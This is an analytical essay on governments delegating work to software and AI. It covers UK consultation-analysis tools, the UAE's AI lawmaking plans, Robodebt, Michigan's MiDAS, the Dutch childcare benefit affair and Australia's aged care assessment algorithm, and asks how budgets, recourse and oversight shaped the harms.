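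The stated reason for using AI to sort consultation responses is cost. Departments often pay private firms to analyse responses, and DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the price at up to £100,000 per consultation and the total at about £20 million a year. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reported that the government-built AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, which informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

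The median checking time in a later trial was 19 seconds per reply. At that rate, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 replies, or roughly 8% of the total. The review team also read replies from stakeholders in detail by hand. If "stakeholders" meant water companies, campaign groups and other organisations, as it usually does, then most members of the public, unlike organisations, could not count on a person reading their reply.

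The later trial concerned a proposal to reform disability benefits. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports that reviewers left the tool's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of replies. When two people reviewed the same reply, they chose identical themes only 65% of the time. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

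This comparison favours the tool, because every reviewer was editing Consult's answer. When two people separately edit the same draft, each edited version is usually closer to the draft than to the other. Reviewers also added almost three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that Consult misses points more often than it invents them.

Reviewers marked 4.5% of replies in the main trial (about 3,200 of 70,738) "none of the above", meaning that the reply made a real point that no listed theme covered. The team reasonably took this low rate as a sign that Consult had missed no common theme, but an uncommon theme can still matter. More encouragingly, the rate was almost the same for disabled (4.41%) and non-disabled (4.39%) respondents.

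The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a fairer test of a similar tool. Researchers listed the themes in 11 sets of replies without seeing CAT's answers, and CAT found 124 of their 165 themes (75%). The share ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. In live consultations, where officials began with CAT's list and amended it, the figure was 90%. Part of that difference may come from better models, and part from people's tendency to accept a list already in front of them.

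Both tools are in limited use. CAT has analysed about 200,000 responses for the Department for Transport, which estimates that it could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. In September 2026, Consult was not accepting new consultations, but DSIT was testing it on a few live ones and planned a wider release in 2027.

### How a minority objection disappears

The following consultation is invented, but its steps resemble those of the British tools. A benefits department proposes requiring claimants with irregular wages to report their earnings online within seven days of the end of each month. If they miss the deadline, the software stops their payments. The department receives 10,000 replies, of which 5,600 support the change. In 100 replies, people point out that someone in hospital can't file a report and could lose her home as a result.

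| Step | What happens to the 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Finding themes | The software labels them "Payments could stop while a claimant is in hospital" |
| Merging | It combines them with 1,900 replies about late payslips and slow internet connections, under "The deadline is too short" |
| Neutral wording | It shortens the heading to "Reporting deadline" |
| Human check | Officials read 120 replies chosen at random; about 24 mention the deadline, and one of those mentions hospital |
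| Summary | The minister reads that most people support the change and that a fifth of replies discussed the reporting deadline |

The minister extends the deadline from seven days to ten. That helps the people with late payslips, who wrote most of the replies under that heading. A cleaner who spends three weeks in hospital still loses her rent money. The software counted every reply, the officials did their check and the minister responded to the concern she saw, but nobody decided that the cleaner should bear the risk.

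The human check can fail here for two reasons. The chance that none of the 120 replies mentions hospital is 0.99^120, or about 30%. An official who does see one may still conclude that the list is complete, because the reply fits under "Reporting deadline" and the check is better at finding missing headings than issues hidden under existing ones.

Even if the objection were kept separate, it might still be overlooked, because it would appear at the bottom of the table with 1% of replies. Incubator for AI excluded themes below 5% when it tested whether Consult's errors changed the ranking, reasoning that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less. The Department for Transport's example of 120 replies assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5% of them, which makes the chance of missing a theme only about 0.2%.

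As a partial remedy, CAT also looks for "golden insights", themes that matter for policy although few people mention them, and officials decide which to keep. The department's guidance also warns that a common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision. This would help the cleaner if the software classed the hospital problem as different in kind from a late payslip, and if the official who saw it on the list understood why.

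Human researchers could also miss the hospital problem when listing themes. The department's guidance tells them to build the list from 100 to 200 replies, and if they read 150, they would have a 22% chance of seeing no mention of hospital. But in a traditional analysis the team then reads the remaining replies to classify them, so its members would come across the problem about 100 times and could tell the policy lead. When a consultation is very large, officials sometimes analyse only a sample, and the software then has the advantage because it processes every reply.

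### Lawmaking plans in the United Arab Emirates and Albania's AI minister

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plans. In April 2025, its government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, under a new cabinet unit called the Regulatory Intelligence Office. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) quotes the country's vice-president, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying that AI would make lawmaking "faster and more precise". The office would build a database of laws, court judgments and public services to track how laws affect society, and AI would use it to make suggestions.

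Those suggestions would depend on what the database measured. If it recorded the time needed to open a business but not how often employers withheld migrant workers' wages, a model would have more evidence for relaxing company law than for tightening labour law.

A white paper followed in January 2026, written by the cabinet's secretariat with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the government carries out the plan. The promised gain is again speed, with lawmaking up to 70% faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*.

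In April 2026, the cabinet went beyond legislation and approved a framework to deploy AI agents across half of government sectors and operations within two years, as Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* announced. The first four agents included one for procurement and one for tax audits, according to Dubai Protocol. In August, the government extended the work from public services to forming policy and making decisions, Noqta (2026) reports.

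It is less clear which decisions people will still make. Mondaq's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight*, a legal commentary on the lawmaking plan, describes human oversight as mandatory. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* says that the agents will "analyze, decide, and execute" across ministries under centralised oversight. Both could be accurate if a small central office supervised systems that did most of the work. The UAE also offers little evidence about the loss of legislative control, because its Federal National Council is mainly advisory.

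Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has attracted more attention than its known activities warrant. Prime Minister Edi Rama assigned it to tackle corruption, and it addressed parliament in 2025. Ruehl, writing in May 2026, says that it runs on OpenAI models and quotes an IT specialist who calls it "just a chatbot" and complains that the public doesn't know what data it relies on or who maintains it. Ruehl gives no example of a decision it has made, so Diella is weak evidence that a government has delegated ministerial power to AI.

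### Who did this work before

Elected politicians seldom write the rules they approve. Civil servants draft them, lobbyists supply clauses, and consultants summarise the public's objections. The argument that AI should not draft rules because unelected drafters have influence therefore applies to the existing arrangements too. Humans also make mistakes. A consultant who charges £100,000 can misfile the hospital problem under "Reporting deadline", and DSIT found that human analysts made procedural errors in about 2.5% of responses, sometimes by missing a reply.

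People also still make the final decision. A minister signs the regulation, and American rules must still go through public comment and can be challenged in court. These safeguards are real, but they take time. If the Transportation Department can produce a draft in 30 days, it can publish far more proposals than before, but a pipeline safety group with two lawyers can't read any more of them than it used to. "Flooding the zone" would weaken outside scrutiny even if every draft was as good as one written by a person.

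A committee that wants to know why a briefing left out rent limits can also question the official who wrote it, who may remember that a landlords' association objected. A model can produce an explanation on request, but, as Caputo warns, that explanation may not reflect what led to the draft.

AI also helps people outside government. In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, used four language models to analyse 592 public comments on HUD's plan to repeal its disparate impact rules, which cover practices that harm a protected group even without intent to discriminate. *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule* (Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi, 2026) describes a "groundswell of dissent". The organisation has its own position, so its summary needs checking as much as HUD's does. But a member of Congress who has both summaries can look for objections that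 appear in only one, and a small legislative staff could run a third analysis cheaply.

### Savings and control

The British tools fit the argument about budgets best, because departments want to spend less on consultants and free officials for other work. The UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* refers to saving 75,000 days of manual analysis. Even if Consult saved the entire £20 million, the difference would not be visible in government spending of more than £1 trillion a year, though a policy team facing a £100,000 bill would notice.

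Cost is one of several reasons for the UAE's agentic AI plan. Ideas Anvil's blog post *UAE Agentic AI plan* lists lower operating costs alongside higher productivity and faster services, and says the government will rate senior leaders on how quickly they adopt the new system. The official announcements emphasize speed and being first in the world more than cost.

Cost savings are a poor explanation for the American repeal tool, because most of the money a company saves when HUD drops a rule never enters HUD's budget. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* argues that Elon Musk, who led DOGE unofficially, had a vision of AI in government that was more about consolidating power than benefiting the public. It adds that little money had been saved by September 2025. The essay mentions similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, whose supporters openly want deregulation. It also points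 out that Ireland used people to revise its old statutes without a partisan aim, and that AI could do similar work if those in charge wanted it to.

The next government would inherit the power to set the criteria. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) compares the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity slow political change. A president with a tool like SweetREX could replace "costs to business" with "insufficient protection for tenants" and have a new list of rules within days. Voters who elected that president might welcome this, but Congress might not if the listed rules carried out statutes it had passed.

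Delegation has therefore reached political functions, but the habit of saving money on casework explains only some of it. A department that automated its consultations to save money could pay officials to read more of the replies and still keep most of the savings. More money for reviewers at HUD would help less, because they were instructed to start by assuming that the rule should be removed.

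## Three completed case histories of automated benefit enforcement

Benefit enforcement means finding people whom the state has overpaid, recovering the money and punishing fraud. It appeals to governments short of money because they expect it to bring money in, while faster casework only saves staff time. Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan all automated part of this work in the 2010s, and each wrongly pursued at least tens of thousands of people. The Australian scheme, Robodebt, is the best documented of the three because a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) obtained officials' emails and legal advice.

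### Robodebt and its savings target

In Australia, the Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying policy and law. Human Services designed Robodebt in late 2014, under a government that had promised to control the budget and reduce debt. The scheme became the main part of a 2015 budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the royal commission's report, as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

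The department already compared the wages people had declared with the annual wages their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year, officers reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files and contacted the people concerned. If that didn't explain the difference, they required the employer to say exactly what it had paid. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have reviewed in that time.

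To make this affordable, the department took its officers out of most cases. It wrote to each recipient, telling her to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she didn't reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software spread her wages evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt, usually with a 10% penalty. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website.

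The savings did not materialise. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions. The estimate had also assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies would turn out to be debts, although most of the recoverable money was probably in the files officers had already reviewed. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million, before refunds and compensation.

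### Income averaging for one worker

Australian law based a person's benefit on what she earned each fortnight, so that she got help when she had little or no work. Suppose a cleaner earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$13,000 in all. Her job ends, and from January to June she claims benefits and truthfully reports no wages. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$13,000 during the financial year, which runs from July to June. The software divides this total by the year's 26 fortnights and gets an average of A$500.

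| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Wages she reported | None required, as she was not on benefits | A$0 |
| Wages after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent undeclared wages | None | A$500 |

She appears to have hidden A$6,500 over her 13 fortnights on benefits. Under a simplified rule, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the penalty, she would owe A$2,860, although she had reported everything correctly.

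If the employer had given the dates of her job, the software would have divided her wages by 13 and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Even with exact dates, averaging would be wrong for someone whose hours changed from week to week. Austaxpolicy notes that students were especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### Objections to Robodebt

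The online system went into full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the system, had debts based on averaging.

Many of them could not easily object. The department used old addresses, so some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department also asked about wages from as long as five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so the cleaner could not have seen that the problem was the division by 26.

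People who did understand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that using averaging to raise debts was unlawful, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. Other members made similar rulings. Human Services disagreed with them but did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. It corrected those debts and kept averaging everyone else's wages. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so other claimants could not cite them. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read one important 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

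Two people took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who replied in September that averaged wages could not prove a debt without other evidence. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that the averaged figures could not establish a debt.

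The minister stopped the practice on 19 November 2019, more than three years after the full launch and about five years after government lawyers first questioned it. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel the debts based on averaging. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's final report on the scheme, estimates that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Robodebt has no reliable error rate because some of these people had been overpaid by a different amount, and nobody knows how many.

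### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. It collected unemployment taxes from employers, paid benefits and looked for fraud. Lower operating costs were one of several aims, along with better service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS is therefore a weaker example of cost-driven automation than Robodebt, which began as a savings measure.

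Government Technology reports that from October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings without human backup, in cases that went back as far as 2007. Associated Press (2017) reported that a class action filed in 2015 alleged MiDAS made such findings after sending out questions. A finding of fraud is more serious than a finding of overpayment because it requires a judgement that the claimant meant to deceive. Software that compares wage records can find a difference between two figures, but it cannot determine from that difference whether the claimant lied, misunderstood the form or gave the right figure when the employer gave the wrong one.

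Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state later reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud cases from this period and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). Some reports instead cite a 92% error rate from an audit, based on judges upholding only 8% of fraud findings on appeal. The state's review is better evidence because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

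About 28,000 other cases had involved some human work. By May 2017, the state had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the officials. Even with officials involved, nearly half of the reviewed cases were wrong, which supports the earlier doubts about sign-off.

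Claimants in Michigan also had trouble objecting. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Many learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or part of their wages. Those who did appeal joined a backlog that had begun before MiDAS and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

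In late 2015 the agency said employees would start checking the system's findings. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), pressure for a full review came from the lawsuits, the auditor, the US Department of Labor and Sander Levin, a member of Congress who called the automated findings a violation of federal law. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state, and the state settled for $20 million. The state had still not replaced MiDAS in December 2023, ten years after its launch, although the system no longer made fraud findings on its own.

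### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the final amount later. In 2013, after press reports of benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. The authority stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used. It also demanded the whole benefit back from parents who lacked documents for only a small part of their costs, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

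In the Netherlands, software had a narrower task than in Australia or Michigan. The tax authority used a risk model trained on earlier cases to select applications for closer inspection. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a practice the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. An official examined each selected application without knowing why the model had selected it.

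Parents could object and go to court, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. By then the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of one group of families, and an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had written that the authority was wrong and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on her memo. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists published what they and the parents had found. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month, and it promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

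### What the software contributed

| | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated debts from averaged wages | Found claimants guilty of fraud | Chose applications for officials to examine |
| Main source of the harm outside the software | Ministers and officials who ignored the law | Heavy penalties and poor notice | A harsh reading of the law, which the courts upheld |
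| End of the practice | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |

Automation did the most direct damage in Michigan, because the software made a judgement that needed a person. State law made the damage worse by allowing a penalty of up to four times the money a claimant had wrongly received. A mistaken finding over $3,000 could therefore leave someone owing $15,000 in repayment and penalty. With a 10% penalty, they would have owed $3,300.

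Most of the harm in the Netherlands would have occurred without software. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the inspections more fairly, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have had to repay everything. The case is strong evidence of what happens when legislators, ministers and courts all favor harsh enforcement, but weaker evidence about the effects of automation.

Robodebt lies between the two. Averaging would have been unlawful even if officers had done it by hand, and in 2015 the department ran a manual version that raised debts in much the same way. Officers had also used averaging before Robodebt, though only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Without automation, however, the department could not have afforded to pursue hundreds of thousands of people. An officer who had to read the cleaner's file and telephone her employer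 would probably have learned within an hour that her job ended in December, but the savings estimate depended on not paying officers to make such checks.

Under the earlier cost model, an agency would save money by using inaccurate software unless a court made it correct every case at once. In Australia a court eventually did so, and the scheme cost far more than it saved. That risk deterred no one in 2015, perhaps because those who wanted the savings did not expect to pay for the correction. The officials who designed the scheme had a budget deadline a few weeks away, and the refunds came five years later.

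### Officials who warned and officials who concealed

Theories of bureaucratic resistance predict that when many people are involved in an unlawful scheme, someone will refuse or speak out, and in Australia several did. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. Parliament would have had to debate a retrospective change to people's entitlements, which the royal commission thought would certainly have met opposition.

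Within weeks the warning had been dropped, and the proposal that went to the cabinet said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission, explains how this happened. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The cabinet's budget committee met for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget and relied on short summaries by the finance department. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone.

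Concealment also undermined the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme. Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report said that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited it against their critics. In August 2018 a private law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

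The two inquiries disagree about how many people knew the scheme still needed legislation. The royal commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought otherwise. The anti-corruption commission accepted that some officials honestly saw no difference between Robodebt and the older use of averaging. It blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver. If the anti-corruption commission is right, involving more officials would not have helped much unless some of them knew the law and had time to apply it.

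The cases suggest that caseworkers protect claimants mostly through ordinary diligence. An officer can discover that a debt is wrong by telephoning an employer, which requires neither courage nor a suspicion that the scheme is unlawful. Automation removed this routine check. The remaining check depended on lawyers and managers confronting their superiors. At Human Services, Social Services and the Dutch tax authority, senior people ignored or suppressed what they were told.

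### Why complaints did not bring a quicker correction

Australian legislators received plenty of usable complaints, although the argument in five steps predicts that weaker recourse will leave legislators with too few. By December 2016, three months after the full launch, newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging was inaccurate. In 2017 a Senate committee recommended that the government halt the scheme at once, according to iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program*. The government refused, and the minister called the committee's report "politically motivated and factually incorrect", according to Sadler's *Calling time on robo-debt scheme*.

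The alarm therefore reached legislators, but they could not make the government respond. Ministers in a parliamentary system normally control the lower house, and Robodebt was a budget measure they had publicly defended. The Senate could hold hearings and publish reports, but it struggled to obtain the evidence that would have settled the matter. *Centrelink's compliance program* (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, 2020) covers the government's claims of immunity over its legal advice and the February 2015 briefing. If senators had been able to read the 2014 warning in 2017, they could have used it to answer the Ombudsman's favourable report.

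Weak recourse still mattered because it made a systematic fault harder to tell from a series of mistakes. Each time the tribunal rejected averaging, Human Services corrected one debt and the ruling was not published. This fits Niu's account of errors that an administration absorbs, although the department needed only unpublished rulings and a cooperative legal team to absorb them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish rulings with important legal conclusions, that agencies show their senior officials such rulings, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

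In Australia, critics identified the fault within months and most of the delay came afterwards, so better monitoring tools would have helped little. Fixing it sooner would have required a way to suspend debts while a court considered the legal question, or a rule that a department must either appeal a tribunal's reading of the law or follow it.

### How far the cases apply to newer systems

These three schemes are poor guides to how often automation fails. We know about them because they harmed so many people so badly that journalists, lawyers and politicians took an interest. A system that underpaid each claimant by a few dollars a week might run for years without a lawsuit, and one that worked well would not lead to a public inquiry. All three governments also ended the practices, so the cases provide no evidence about what happens when nobody manages to stop them.

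The three cases involved little learned AI. Robodebt's central error was a division that anyone who knew the method could repeat with a calculator, and Carney called it "a simple issue". Ending the scheme still took almost three years from his first ruling. A lawyer could find it harder to challenge a learned model that misread irregular wages, because there would be no single rule to put before a court. The Dutch risk model is the nearest example, and parents had no practical way to discover that it had selected them or why.

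None of these systems was misaligned in the AI safety sense. Robodebt, for example, averaged wages because its designers intended it to. The cases are evidence about whether budgets encourage delegation and whether recourse and legislative control can fail, but not about whether such failures would make a misaligned model more dangerous. They also give a rough idea of how long a harmful system can stay in use after outsiders have understood the fault, if the government wants to keep it.

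### Whether democratic correction worked

Someone who received a Robodebt notice in 2016 could reasonably say that recourse had failed. The notice did not explain the debt, a successful appeal helped only the person who made it, and the Ombudsman approved the scheme. The first class action settlement, in 2021, provided A$112 million, including legal costs. More than half of those paid got less than A$300, and one in four got less than A$50. Some people had gone without food to repay debts they did not owe, and the scheme has been linked to several suicides.

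Later events can also be read the opposite way, as democratic accountability working as its supporters would hope. The government lost the 2022 election to a party that had promised a royal commission. The commission exposed documents that the Senate had been unable to get, and this evidence led lawyers to reopen the class action. In 2025 the new government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) lists "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence" among the judgment's subjects.

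About 125,000 registered claimants will share the settlement money, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). The article puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion that the 2015 package was supposed to save. To qualify, people had to register by 6 March 2026, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Those who registered amount to less than a third of the 433,000 people against whom the government had raised debts, though some of the rest may not have been eligible. Deadlines are normal in class actions, but this one, like Robodebt itself, left it to people to answer an official notice about events many years earlier.

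Individual accountability has been more limited. In 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The resulting investigation found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both have retired. Neither will be prosecuted, because the law bars criminal courts from hearing the key admissions they made to investigators. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. The Independent Australia opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the commission for questioning all 39 witnesses in private.

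Australians were able to remove a government, learn what it had done and obtain compensation, but too late to protect people who needed their benefits that fortnight. The commission thought that competent independent legal advice before the cabinet's decision would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until parliament changed the law. Budget rules now require departments to attach to a proposal any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, and the government told the commission in February 2026 that it had made this change. The rule protects people only if somebody asks for the advice, and it does not cover systems that an agency builds within its existing budget and never takes to the cabinet.

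## A case still open: Australia's aged care and disability assessment algorithms

A little over two years after the Robodebt royal commission reported, Australia's government began using an algorithm to set how much home care an older person can have. Assessors record the person's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. Since 1 November 2025, the tool's scoring rules have set the person's funding and their priority in the queue under the Support at Home programme. The assessor can't replace the result. A year after the launch, the government and the Senate still disagreed about who should be able to correct it.

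### How the tool sets funding and priority

Previously, a clinical assessor gathered information about an older person and then used her own judgement to approve a level of care, as described in Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. The questionnaire was introduced before the automation. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New tool for aged care assessments*, it started on 1 July 2024 to collect more information and did not change eligibility.

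A trained assessor still interviews every applicant, usually at home. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the process can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs and that about 24% of assessments are done by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor enters answers about matters such as mobility and cognition. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another a priority category. The national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based.

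Support at Home has eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A one-level mistake changes the value of a person's care by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A mistake in the priority category can delay a person's care. In June 2026, people in the urgent category received care within a month, while those in the standard category waited seven to eight months.

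A second official, the assessor delegate, checks the answers against the assessor's notes before the result takes effect. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the health department, told the inquiry that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". No official has to judge whether the level of care suits the person.

Assessors can also write free-text notes, which they use to draw up a support plan, but the notes do not enter the calculation. Suppose two women give the same answers because each needs some help to wash and can walk only a short distance. One is recovering from a broken hip. The other has motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body, and the assessor notes that she will probably need lifting within three months. If no scored question covers the speed of decline, both women get the same result. The delegate can't fix this by checking the answers,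 because they are all correct.

The example is invented, but Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to classify people who were deteriorating quickly as urgent. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. This helps one group whose diagnosis is easy to name, but people with several lesser conditions that make each other worse have no such pathway.

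Another reason for doubt is that the scoring relies on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers implies. It would be better to record what care people with different needs actually require and then check whether that care leads to good outcomes, but the Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone did this. The questionnaire also combines 11 existing tests, each with its own error rate. The article warns that these errors compound, but random errors can also partly cancel out, so the number of tests doesn't show how accurate the result is.

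Lynda Henderson, who helped develop the tool, told the Guardian that she did not object to the questions but thought the scoring was ridiculously simple. Scarr (2026) quotes her in *Senate Speech* as saying that the worst thing the government did was to stop assessors from overriding the tool.

### Why assessors lost the override

The override was part of the design for several years. Officials began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. Early departmental guidance promised assessors the same power, Liao reports. The government removed the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the algorithm began to set funding.

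Officials justify the change as a way to make assessments more consistent. Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division, told the inquiry that people with similar needs had received very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in how frail local populations are probably don't explain a gap that large. Older people who received less care because they had a stricter assessor had good reason to want a common rule.

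The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has also explained why he would not let assessors depart from the rule. In the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026), he described assessors as highly trained people who naturally want to get "the very best thing available" for the person in need in front of them. If he is right, assessors would use an override mostly to raise funding, which makes concerns about consistency hard to separate from concerns about cost.

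Rae denies that cost was the reason. "This has not been based on any financial savings," he said in the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), adding that investment in aged care had risen by more than 40% in four years. But a government can increase a budget and still want to limit how much of it each assessor can commit. Rae had said in April, in the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Melbourne* (2026), that a A$40 billion system "has to be sustainable".

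Rae's estimate of what an override would cost is stronger evidence. In *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, Egan (2026) reports that Rae put the cost of a bill to restore the override at A$6 billion to A$11 billion, a claim Egan calls unsubstantiated. If the lower figure covers four years and each override adds A$10,000 a year to someone's care, assessors would have to raise the funding of 150,000 people, more than a third of those in the programme. Rae also said that his narrower remedy would probably apply to only a "small number of people". If the tool gives the wrong result so rarely, an override should cost little, unless assessors used it far too freely.

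Part of the estimate could come from other provisions of the bill, such as a right to backdated reassessment. The bill would let assessors override the tool only when it had understated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). An override that also let assessors correct overstatements would cost less and fit the aim of consistency better, especially if assessors had to record their reasons and auditors compared them across regions.

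Government Career's *Aged care adjustments pass* reports that the whole reform package would save A$12.6 billion over 11 years, but it attributes the savings to higher charges for people who can afford them, so the figure does not settle the question.

Ministers and officials also point to A$4 billion that recipients had left unspent under the old programme, which they take as a sign that some people had more funding than they needed. But some recipients may have left money unspent because they could not find a carer. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that when an MP said the government had underspent on aged care by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, Rae blamed providers' limited capacity.

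The government probably wanted both consistency and control over spending. This supports the first step of the argument, that budgets push agencies to delegate, but the budgetary reason differs from the one in the cost model. Assessors still spend hours with each applicant, so the algorithm saves little of their time. It is financially useful because it controls how much care they can award, and the cost model left out spending on benefits. A government can therefore have a budgetary reason to take decisions away from officials even if it keeps paying them.

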